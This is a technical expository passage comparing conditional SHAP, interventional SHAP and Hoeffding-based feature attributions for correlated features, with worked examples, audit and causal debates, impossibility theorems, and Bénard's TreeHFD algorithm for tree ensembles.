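They also prove a result that is useful for correlated features. If v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S, and equals the model's output when S contains all features, then the dividends of v form a decomposition of the model. Conversely, every decomposition comes from exactly one such value function, where v(S) is the sum of the components for all subsets of S. Choosing a value function is therefore equivalent to choosing a decomposition.

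### Three value functions for correlated features

Suppose again that we know only the applicant's income. Conditional SHAP averages the model's estimates for people with that income, so it uses the postcodes such people tend to have. Interventional SHAP gives her income to everyone in the reference population, leaves their postcodes unchanged, and averages the resulting estimates. The two averages are equal when the features are independent.

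Writers use the name "SHAP" for both the conditional and the interventional versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, and Biccari and colleagues define SHAP through conditional expectations. But Bordt and von Luxburg note that KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, approximates the interventional version.

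The Hoeffding effects give a third value function. Ferrere and colleagues treat each effect as a dividend and split it equally among its features, which they present as a generalisation of SHAP to dependent categorical features. By Bordt and von Luxburg's result, the corresponding value function assigns each feature set S the sum of the effects of all subsets of S. Il Idrissi and colleagues use this sum, which is an oblique projection, in place of the conditional expectation.

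Il Idrissi and colleagues' theorem about the inclusion-exclusion formula therefore applies directly to SHAP. The dividends of conditional SHAP equal the Hoeffding effects for every model only if the features are independent. When features are correlated, the dividends still add up to the model's output. Herren and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that earlier versions of their paper did not make this distinction clear.

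This difference is easy to miss because Fumagalli and colleagues call the components of all three of their decompositions (baseline, marginal and conditional) functional ANOVA effects, even when features are correlated. For such features, their conditional effects are the dividends of conditional SHAP, not the Hoeffding effects.

### One model, one input, three answers

Let X1 and X2 be Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and let the model output X1·X2. Its average output is r. For conditional SHAP, X2 averages r·x1 among inputs with X1 = x1, so the output averages r·x1². Subtracting the constant gives a main effect of

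r·(x1² − 1)

For interventional SHAP, we set X1 to x1 without changing the distribution of X2. X2 then averages 0, and so does the output. Subtracting the constant gives a main effect of

−r

This is the same for every value of X1, as in the weight-loss example.

The Hoeffding main effects have to satisfy the equation from the section on hierarchical orthogonality:

f1(x1) + E(f2(X2) | X1 = x1) = r·(x1² − 1)

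By symmetry, we can try a·(x² − 1) for both features. Given X1 = x1, X2 has mean r·x1 and variance 1 − r², so X2² − 1 averages r²·(x1² − 1). The equation becomes a + a·r² = r, and the main effect is

r/(1 + r²) · (x1² − 1)

In each decomposition, the interaction is the output minus the constant and both main effects. For r = 0.5 and the input (2, 0), the output is 0 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of −0.5 to divide.

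| Decomposition | Constant | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Interaction | Attribution to X1 | Attribution to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding effects | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.55 | −1.05 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

For the same model, data and input, the attribution to X1 is positive in two rows and negative in the third because the value functions differ. If we learn that X1 = 2, we expect X2 to be around 1 and the output to average 2. Conditional SHAP therefore gives X1 a positive attribution, and gives X2 a negative one because X2 is actually 0. Interventional SHAP combines X1 = 2 with values of X2 from the whole population. The output then averages 0, below the baseline of 0.5, so X1 gets a negative attribution.

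All three attributions to X1 have the form

(x1·x2 − r)/2 + c·(x1² − x2²)/2

where c is 0 for interventional SHAP, r/(1 + r²) for Hoeffding effects and r for conditional SHAP. For X2, the second term has the opposite sign. The methods therefore agree whenever the two values are equally far from zero, and they disagree most when one value is typical and the other extreme. In this model the Hoeffding-based attribution always lies between the other two, and at r = 0.5 it is 80% of the way from the interventional to the conditional one. That is not a general rule.

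None of the three describes what would happen if X1 changed. While X2 is 0, the output is 0 for every value of X1, but moving X1 further from zero increases the conditional attribution to X1 and decreases the one to X2 by the same amount. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to a common belief, Shapley values do not describe how the model behaves near the input.

Bénard gives formulas for a larger model, which provide a check:

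sin(2π·X1) + X1·X2 + X3·X4

It has six Gaussian features, with correlation r between each pair, and does not use X5 or X6. Apart from the sine, his Hoeffding and interventional main effects of X1 are r/(1 + r²)·(x² − 1) and −r, as above, but his conditional main effect becomes r·(1 + r)·(x² − 1). The extra term, r²·(x² − 1), arises because X1 also helps predict the product X3·X4, so the term disappears in the two-feature model. Fumagalli and colleagues' formulas for two Gaussian features confirm both SHAP results.

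Correlation also complicates the conditional decomposition in Bénard's example. Only seven of the 64 Hoeffding components are nonzero: the constant, four main effects and two interactions. The same seven are nonzero for interventional SHAP, but all 64 are nonzero for conditional SHAP. Averaging a feature's first and last contributions is then no longer an exact shortcut, even though the model has only pairwise interactions.

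### What the axioms leave open

All three rows of the table satisfy Shapley's axioms, because each row divides its own dividends equally. The axioms determine the attributions once we have a value function, but they don't help us choose one, so they can't justify one version of SHAP over another. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of value functions renders "the uniqueness result meaningless". This goes a little too far, since the axioms do settle how to divide interactions.

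Sundararajan and Najmi show that properties of the value function need not be properties of the model. In one example, the model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. Almost all inputs have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2, but one very rare input has x = 5 and y = 5. Its output is 25, about 22.5 above average. Since x = 5 implies y = 5, conditional SHAP gives each feature 11.25. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because x changes the value function.

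They also report that conditional SHAP violates linearity, but their example compares different sets of features. It treats y² as a model with one feature and y² + x as a model with two. If both features are present throughout, the attributions add up. The feature y gets 11.25 from the model y², 2 from the model x, and 13.25 from their sum. The example does show that adding a column the model ignores can halve the attribution to a column it uses.

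A third example is harder to dismiss. The model is 100·x + y, and the only possible inputs are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally likely. At (1, 0), the attribution to y is

½·[(100 − 67.3) + (100 − 100.5)] = 16.1

Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1 but lowers conditional SHAP's attribution to y by 24, to −7.9, because y = 0 implies x = 1, which adds far more to the output than y does. Interventional SHAP and the Hoeffding effects both attribute −0.67 to y at (1, 0) and +0.33 at (1, 1).

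Sundararajan and Najmi respond by imposing axioms on the model itself and replacing unknown features with the values of a single baseline input. They prove that the resulting method, "Baseline Shapley", is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, independence from the units of measurement, and demand monotonicity, which requires that a feature's attribution increase with its value if the output does.

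However, replacing demand monotonicity with another axiom leads to a different method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the model (X1 + X2)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to X1 and 46 to X2, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36. Both methods still require the user to choose the baseline.

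### A feature the model never uses

The effect of correlation on conditional SHAP is easiest to see when the model outputs X1 and does not use X2. Let the features again be Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. It is x1 if we know X1, r·x2 if we know only X2, and x1 if we know both. The attributions are therefore

X1: x1 − r·x2/2
X2: r·x2/2

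If r = 0.9 and both features equal 2, conditional SHAP gives 1.1 to X1 and 0.9 to X2. Interventional SHAP and the Hoeffding effects give 2 to X1 and 0 to X2.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of them, but conditional SHAP also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven features.

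They computed conditional averages from the patients who exactly matched the known values, which creates a further problem when values rarely repeat. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, any one of them is enough to identify the patient and the output, so all ten features get the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to produce this result. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

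Correlation has a similar effect on shares of variance. Owen and Clémentine Prieur extended the Shapley division of variance to dependent inputs in 2017. The value of a subset S is the variance of E(f | X_S), that is, the variance its features can explain. In the model that outputs X1, this is 1 for X1, r² for X2 and 1 for both. The unused feature therefore gets

½·[r² + (1 − 1)] = r²/2

For r = 0.9, this is 40.5% of the variance.

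No Shapley share can be negative, since learning another feature never reduces the variance we can explain. For the model 2·X1 + X2 with a correlation of −0.8, the indices of Chastaing and colleagues were 133% and −33%. X1 alone explains a variance of 1.44, X2 alone explains 0.36, and together they explain 1.8, so the Shapley shares are 80% and 20%. These look more like ordinary percentages, but they don't show that X2 dampens the variation from X1.

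### Averages over baselines

Interventional SHAP avoids giving credit to unused features because it runs the model on artificial inputs. Herren and colleagues show that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the attributions obtained by using each row of the reference data as a single baseline. Those attributions can differ widely between baselines, and the average doesn't show this.

The earlier example, with the model X1·X2 and the input (2, 0), illustrates this when each feature in the reference data is either +1 or −1. The two features agree in 75% of the data, which again gives a correlation of 0.5.

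| Baseline | Share of reference data | Attribution to X1 | Attribution to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3/8 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 3/8 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1/8 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 1/8 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Weighted average | | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The averages match the Gaussian example, but no single baseline gives −0.25 to either feature. The attributions to X1 range from −1.5 to 1.5.

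The average also depends on whether the reference rows are real. Some implementations draw each feature separately, which replaces the actual distribution with a product measure. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of multiplying two fair bits that are always equal. The product averages 1/2 over real rows but 1/4 when the bits are drawn independently. In the Gaussian example, independent draws would change both attributions from −0.25 to 0. Zero is the Hoeffding-based value for independent features, because all the methods give the same attributions under a product measure.

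The calculation still combines values from different people when the baselines are real rows. With the baseline (1, 1), we have to run the model on (2, 1) and (1, 0), even if these combinations never occur.

### Identical features

Suppose X1 and X2 are identical fair bits. The four models below make the same predictions at the only possible inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but some of their predictions would differ if the bits did. The table gives the attributions to X1 and X2 at (1, 1), where the output is 1/2 above average.

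| Model | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| X2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| X1 AND X2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| X1, except that (1, 0) gives 100 | 1/4, 1/4 | 25.25, −24.75 |

Interventional SHAP distinguishes models that use different bits, which an auditor may want. But in the last row, the model's output for one impossible input produces attributions about fifty times as large as their sum.

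The Hoeffding effects are not unique here (see the section on shared information), so someone who computes them has to choose how to split the credit between the two features. SHAP returns a single pair of numbers without indicating that other pairs are also consistent with the data.

Conditional SHAP splits the attribution according to the symmetry axiom. Either bit alone determines the output, so the two are interchangeable in the value function and get equal attributions. With three more copies of the bit, each of the five columns would get 1/10, so a feature could seem unimportant only because the data contain several copies of it. In interventional SHAP, the split depends on the model's outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which can't be checked against any data.

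The equal split does have an advantage for features that are almost identical. If we replace one model with another, each value of v in conditional SHAP changes by a conditional expectation of the difference between their outputs. This expectation is a projection, so its mean square can't exceed that of the difference. The same bound holds for the change in each feature's contribution to a subset, and the Shapley value is an average of these contributions. Conditional attributions therefore never change by more than the predictions do, in root mean square over the data.

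Neither of the other methods has this guarantee. In the earlier example of Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99, switching from the model X1 to the model X2 changes the predictions by 0.14 in root mean square and the conditional attribution to X1 by only 0.07. The Hoeffding-based and interventional attributions to X1 both fall from x1 to zero, a root mean square change of 1. Conditional SHAP is stable here because it depends on the information that a feature carries, which the two features share almost completely. This is also why it gives credit to unused features.

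### Additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, interventional SHAP returns those functions, apart from constants, however strongly the features are correlated. They checked this by training an additive model on census data and applying the default KernelSHAP software. The SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. When the Hoeffding effects are unique, they give the same centred curves, so the two methods agree for additive models. Conditional SHAP recovers the one-feature functions only when the features are independent, as in the earlier example of the model that outputs X1.

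For other models, the methods can give different attributions even when they assign zero to the same unused features, as they did for the product X1·X2. In Bénard's experiments, TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree ensembles, came closer to the Hoeffding effects than to either version of SHAP.

The table compares the exact quantities, before any error from estimating them.

| Property | Hoeffding-based values | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
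|---|---|---|---|
| Add up to the output minus its average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divide Hoeffding's components equally if features are independent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the same if features are correlated | Yes, if the effects are unique | Not in general | Not in general |
| Give zero to a feature the model never uses | Yes, if the effects are unique | Not in general | Yes |
| Return the centred curves of an additive model | Yes, if the effects are unique | Not in general | Yes |
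| Agree for models with the same outputs on all possible inputs | Yes, if the effects are unique | Yes | Not in general |
| Change no more than the predictions do, in root mean square | Not in general | Yes | Not in general |
| Divide credit between identical features | Undetermined | Equally | According to outputs for impossible inputs |

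## Which attribution to prefer: the arguments over conditional, interventional and Hoeffding-based values

An analyst who calls income "important" might mean that the bank's model relies on the income field, or that income predicts repayment among real applicants. *Model independent feature attributions* observes that it is often unclear whether such statements describe a model or the process that generated the data. Much of the argument over correlated features comes from this ambiguity, but some disagreements remain even when analysts specify which they mean.

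### The case for setting inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional SHAP with a causal argument. It has three premises:

1. A model's inputs are causes of its output, because the program computes the output from them.
2. To find out what a cause contributes, we set it to a value and leave the other causes alone.
3. We can set a program's inputs separately, even if the corresponding features move together in the world.

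A clerk can type a new income into the bank's form without changing the postcode field. Janzing and colleagues therefore use different symbols for a person's true features and the inputs to the program. When the income is set this way, the postcode input should keep its usual distribution instead of shifting towards the postcodes typical of that income. This rule gives the value function of interventional SHAP. If several features are unknown, they stay correlated with one another but become independent of the known ones.

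The argument's only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output. It does not depend on whether income affects where people live. Lundberg and Lee justified unconditional averages as a convenient approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues reply that unconditional averages are the right quantity, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages are making it worse.

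Setting inputs separately can produce impossible combinations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a model with a feature X3 that an engineer computed as X1·X2. If we set X1 and X2 and draw X3 from the population, X3 will almost never equal X1·X2. The model still returns a number, so the interventional value exists, but nothing in training made that number likely to be sensible. The causal argument identifies the right average for the question "what if we set this input?", but it doesn't show that the answer is useful when the resulting combination is impossible.

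Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these cannot settle which attribution to prefer. In one, they repeatedly picked four features from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They then compared conditional and interventional SHAP values with a "true" attribution, the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For a linear model, this is by definition the interventional SHAP value, so the interventional method was bound to match it better. The experiment used only linear models, so it also could not reveal the harm from erratic extrapolation.

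### The case for staying with the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues assume that only a model's behaviour on realistic inputs matters. If X3 always equals X1·X2, we can add any multiple of X3 − X1·X2 to the model without changing its predictions on those inputs. They argue that the original and modified models should therefore get the same explanation. Conditional SHAP guarantees this, unlike interventional SHAP.

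This premise rules out interventional SHAP, but it doesn't favor conditional SHAP over Hoeffding-based values, which also depend only on the model's outputs for possible inputs, provided the effects are unique.

Frye and colleagues support their case with a test in which they knew why each outlier was unusual. They generated points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In 1% of the points, the first five readings showed the opposite bit. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, which identified these outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. The interventional calculation combines readings from points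 with different hidden bits, which creates additional outliers.

A simplified calculation shows why conditional SHAP gives more credit to the first five features. Without noise, we can recognise the outlier as soon as we know one of the first five readings and one of the other fifteen. In a random order, one of the fifteen comes first with probability 15/20. When that happens, the credit goes to whichever of the five appears first. The five therefore share 75% of the credit, or 15% each, and the other fifteen share the remaining 25%, or less than 2% each.

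In another experiment, Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest, averaged over the data. For an accurate model, then, conditional SHAP shows which features carry information about the outcome. This is helpful to someone studying drug use but less helpful for comparing two accurate models, since both will get similar attributions even if they use different features.

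### Auditing for a protected attribute

The disagreement matters in practice when an auditor checks whether a model uses a protected attribute such as sex. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional SHAP value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

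A small example shows what each method measures. Suppose sex and a proxy for it are fair bits that agree for 98.5% of people, and that one model outputs sex while another outputs the proxy. The attributions for a person with both bits equal to 1 are as follows.

| Method | Model that outputs sex: sex, proxy | Model that outputs the proxy: sex, proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50 |
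| Hoeffding-based values | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.26, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.26 |

The 0.24 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the program reads the sex field, because the second model never reads it. Defenders of conditional SHAP reply that the proxy carries almost the same information as that field. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which an apparently neutral variable stands in for a protected one, and an auditor who looked only at the zeros would miss it.

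Both sides are right about their own question, but conditional SHAP is imprecise even for detecting proxies, because it also credits a feature that merely happens to be correlated with legitimate inputs. Copying a column also dilutes its credit, and Kumar and colleagues prove that adding the copies' shares together doesn't in general restore the original attribution. For example, for the AND of two independent fair bits, A and B, each bit gets 3/8 at (1, 1). If we add a column C that copies B, A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. So if B is the protected attribute and C is a perfect proxy, including C in the audit cuts B's attribution by more than half, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

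An auditor can find out whether predictions differ by sex by directly comparing the average output for men and women. In the example of sex and its proxy, the difference is 1 for the first model and 0.97 for the second, and including other columns cannot reduce it. The auditor can also test whether the program reads the sex field by changing only that field and checking whether the output changes.

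Interventional SHAP has its own weakness in audits. Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and others built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

### A different method for each question

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. It recommends interventional SHAP for understanding a particular model and conditional SHAP for using a model to learn about the world.

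Their example of the first purpose is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

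This result was also guaranteed. In a logistic regression, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is exactly how far the log-odds fall when we set that feature to its average, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature at a time. Someone who takes a second job to raise her income may also change her working hours and savings, which the bank's model may use too.

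For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by adding up the measurements of 40 of 1,000 genes, plus some noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to select only a few features from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them by interventional SHAP. If the Lasso selects the wrong gene from a group, conditional SHAP gives some of that gene's credit to the right one. It also gives credit to genes that have no effect, so the ranking is a list of candidates for further testing.

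Chen and colleagues got about the same benefit from interventional SHAP by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional SHAP calculation took six hours on a laptop. The example therefore supports spreading credit over correlated genes when searching for candidates, but changing the model can achieve this without conditional SHAP.

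"True to the model" and "true to the data" have become standard labels, but writers still mix up which researchers support which version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares both versions on four prediction tasks with US census data, lists Frye and colleagues as supporting the interventional version and Sundararajan and Najmi as supporting the conditional one, the reverse of what they argue in their papers.

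### The case against Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP a "catch-22" because the conditional version requires the analyst to model how all the features depend on one another, while the interventional version relies on inputs that the model was never trained to handle. They conclude that Shapley values are poor explanations except in narrow settings, and several of their reasons are unrelated to correlation.

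People usually explain an event by contrasting it with a particular alternative. Suppose a beetle's wings grow unusually long if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing credit among the three factors conflicts with this way of explaining. The conflict is milder than they suggest, because the ranking is sensible. Compared with a beetle that has none of the three factors, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. But a reader can't tell from these numbers alone which factor was necessary.

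A more serious problem is the one that arose with the model X1·X2: an attribution doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate it with only one feature, in the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, and so is the attribution. This large positive number might encourage someone to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum.

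*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example to attribution methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

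Consider one input, one feature and two possible ways in which the output could respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising or falling. A user sees only the attributions and has to guess which response is correct. For any guessing rule, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

worst-case accuracy for rising models + worst-case accuracy for falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule can guarantee anything better than chance. The theorem makes two assumptions:

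- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference measure gives some probability to values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The models under consideration include functions that follow either response inside the neighbourhood and consist of a couple of linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

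The proof uses two models that have the same attribution but respond differently to a change in the feature. If a model depends on only one feature, that feature's attribution is the output minus the average output. We can move the average to any value by changing the model far from the input, without affecting its behaviour nearby. For example, at x = 1.1 the model above has an output and attribution of 1.99. The line 1.81·x has the same output and attribution there, but raising x increases the line's output and lowers the model's.

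The construction needs only one feature, so a better treatment of correlation cannot avoid it. Interventional SHAP is complete and linear, and so are Hoeffding-based values when the effects are unique. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because it assigns attribution to features that the model doesn't use. The theorem as worded does not cover conditional SHAP, but the method still fails under the same construction, because raising the model's output far from the input lowers the feature's attribution in the orders where that feature comes first and never raises it in the others.

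The result concerns worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs with the relevant changes.

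Later writers sometimes misstate the theorem. It is about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Very simple models are enough for the counterexamples, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents the theorem as a result about highly complex models. That paper also gives its own impossibility result for a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups of features in response.

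### Do Hoeffding-based values avoid the dilemma?

Bénard objects to conditional SHAP because it gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and to interventional SHAP because it relies on regions with almost no data. Hoeffding-based values seem to avoid both problems when the effects are unique. Ferrere and colleagues claim the same advantages for categorical features, although unused features can receive nonzero values when some combinations of categories are missing.

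Even when the effects are unique and the calculation stays within the data distribution, the attributions can depend heavily on the model's outputs for the rarest inputs. In the example of sex and its proxy, the two models differ only for the 1.5% of people whose bits disagree, so the outputs for these people determine which bit gets all the credit. If the training data contained few such people, those outputs may be unreliable.

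Bénard also claims that his version of the Hoeffding decomposition performs "causal variable selection". He proves that, for a decision tree, it excludes exactly the same features as interventional SHAP. Janzing and colleagues gave interventional SHAP a causal justification, so he takes the selection to be causal as well.

The theorem covers which features have any effect, but not how large the effects are. In the earlier model X1·X2, with Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.5, setting X1 to any value leaves the average output at 0. But the Hoeffding main effect of X1, 0.4·(X1² − 1), rises by 1.2 between X1 = 1 and X1 = 2, so it can't be the effect of setting the program's input.

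It is also not necessarily the effect of changing X1 in the world, which depends on why the features are correlated. The table compares the average change in the output when X1 goes from 1 to 2.

| Quantity | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Set the program's input X1 | 0 |
| Change X1 in the world, if X1 affects X2 | +1.5 |
| Change X1 in the world, if X2 affects X1 | 0 |
| Change X1 in the world, if a third factor affects both | 0 |
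| Main effect in interventional SHAP | 0 |
| Main effect in conditional SHAP | +1.5 |
| Hoeffding main effect | +1.2 |

The second row assumes that the influence of X1 on X2 accounts for the whole correlation. The Hoeffding main effect depends only on the model and the joint distribution of the features, which are the same in all three cases, so it can't reflect the causal structure. It could still match a mixture of causes by coincidence.

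Bénard's causal language also does not clearly separate the model's output from the real outcome. In his setup, Y is the real outcome that the model tries to predict, and he credits Janzing and colleagues with showing that interventional SHAP gives the causal effects of the features on Y. But they use Y for the number that the program computes, and state that it is not a property of the external world. For example, if a model uses a barometer reading to predict rain, interventional SHAP will attribute the forecast to the reading, even though moving the needle by hand would change only the forecast and have no effect on the weather.

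Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it means asking which axioms one prefers. This is reasonable when nobody has specified what the attribution should measure. But if we want to know how setting X1 changes the average output of X1·X2, the correct answer is that it doesn't, and a method that reports +1.2 is measuring something else.

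### Causes in the world

Some people want to know how changes in the world would affect a model's output. An applicant may ask whether more education would improve her chances of approval, even if the bank's model uses income and ignores education. The answer depends on whether education raises income. Two variants of the Shapley value incorporate such causal knowledge.

Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020. Their value function models an intervention that sets the known features in the world, so the features they affect change too. If education affects income, setting education changes the distribution of income, but setting income does not change education. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that the method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which.

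Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat introduced in 2019, keep the conditional value function but change which feature orders are averaged. They can include only orders that place causes before their effects, which means giving up the symmetry axiom. Kumar and colleagues explain that the method can also use incomplete causal knowledge, by excluding only the orders that this knowledge rules out.

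The earlier example of an unused feature shows how the two variants differ. Suppose the model outputs income and ignores education, where the two features again have a correlation of 0.9 and a value of 2 each. The table gives the attributions to income and education under three explanations of the correlation.

| Method | Education affects income | Income affects education | A third factor affects both |
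|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Hoeffding-based values | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.1, 0.9 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.2, 1.8 | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |

Only the last two rows depend on the causal structure. If education affects income, the causal version gives education half of its effect on the output, because it averages over both feature orders. The asymmetric version gives education the whole effect of 1.8 and leaves income with the 0.2 that education doesn't explain. If a third factor affects both and neither feature causes the other, the order is unrestricted, so the asymmetric version gives the same result as conditional SHAP. Education then gets 0.9, although more education would not change the applicant's income or her score.

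*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) makes a similar point about conditional SHAP with an example about a gene and smoking. It concludes that the attributions can mislead readers who want causal explanations, and traces the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley value itself. The subtitle of *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the broader claim that "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context". This is true of claims about the world, but computing the effect of setting a program's inputs requires no causal graph.

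Kumar and colleagues regard the sensitivity of asymmetric Shapley values to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Some sensitivity is unavoidable, because the three columns describe situations in which more education would affect the applicant differently, and no method can distinguish these situations using only the model and the joint distribution. An analyst who is unsure of the graph can calculate the attributions under each plausible one. With asymmetric Shapley values, the attribution to education would range from 0 to 1.8.

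## Computing Hoeffding effects from data, and how they compare with SHAP in experiments

The examples so far had a few features with a known distribution, so one could solve for the Hoeffding effects by hand. This is harder for a trained model. The inclusion-exclusion formula fails for correlated features, so one has to solve for all the components together, using equations that involve the joint probabilities of the feature values. An analyst rarely knows these probabilities. She has only a sample, and a few thousand rows are far too few to estimate the joint density of twenty features.

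In slides for a 2025 conference, Bénard wrote that Hoeffding effects had a formula when features were independent, and that purification could compute them for tree ensembles when features were correlated but their distribution was known. Computing them from only a sample was still an open problem. His own algorithm addresses it for tree ensembles, and Ferrere and colleagues have since published methods for categorical and for continuous features.

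### TreeHFD: a grid for each tree

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, relies on a decision tree having only finitely many outputs. Suppose one tree in the bank's model splits applicants by income at $40,000, then splits the lower-income group by age at 30 and the higher-income group by age at 50. TreeHFD extends every split across the whole input space. This divides income into two intervals and age into three, forming a grid of six cells, and the tree's output is constant within each cell.

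On this grid every component is a short table. The constant takes one number, the main effects take two and three, and the interaction takes six, so there are twelve unknowns. They have to satisfy these equations:

1. In each of the six cells, the components add up to the tree's output.
2. Each of the two main effects averages to zero.
3. The interaction averages to zero within each of the two income intervals and each of the three age intervals.

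That gives thirteen equations, but one is redundant because the income conditions and the age conditions each imply that the interaction averages to zero overall. If every cell contains applicants, the remaining twelve equations determine the twelve unknowns. The averages depend only on the share of applicants in each cell, which TreeHFD estimates by counting, so it doesn't need to estimate a density.

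The algorithm solves the equations by least squares, minimising the squared error in reproducing the tree plus a penalty for every average that should be zero but isn't. It does this separately for each tree and then adds up the tables. By default it keeps only main effects and pairwise interactions. A tree that uses three or more features may also need higher-order interactions, and without them the solution is a compromise between reproducing the tree and satisfying the zero-average conditions. The running time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with tree depth, so Bénard first prunes the deep trees of random forests.

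The result only approximates the Hoeffding effects, because the averages are zero for each interval of income and not for each exact income. This amounts to replacing the density with its average in each cell. An interaction is still uncorrelated with its main effects within one tree, but small correlations can remain across the ensemble, where each tree has its own grid. Bénard bounds these correlations by a quantity that shrinks as the density varies less within cells.

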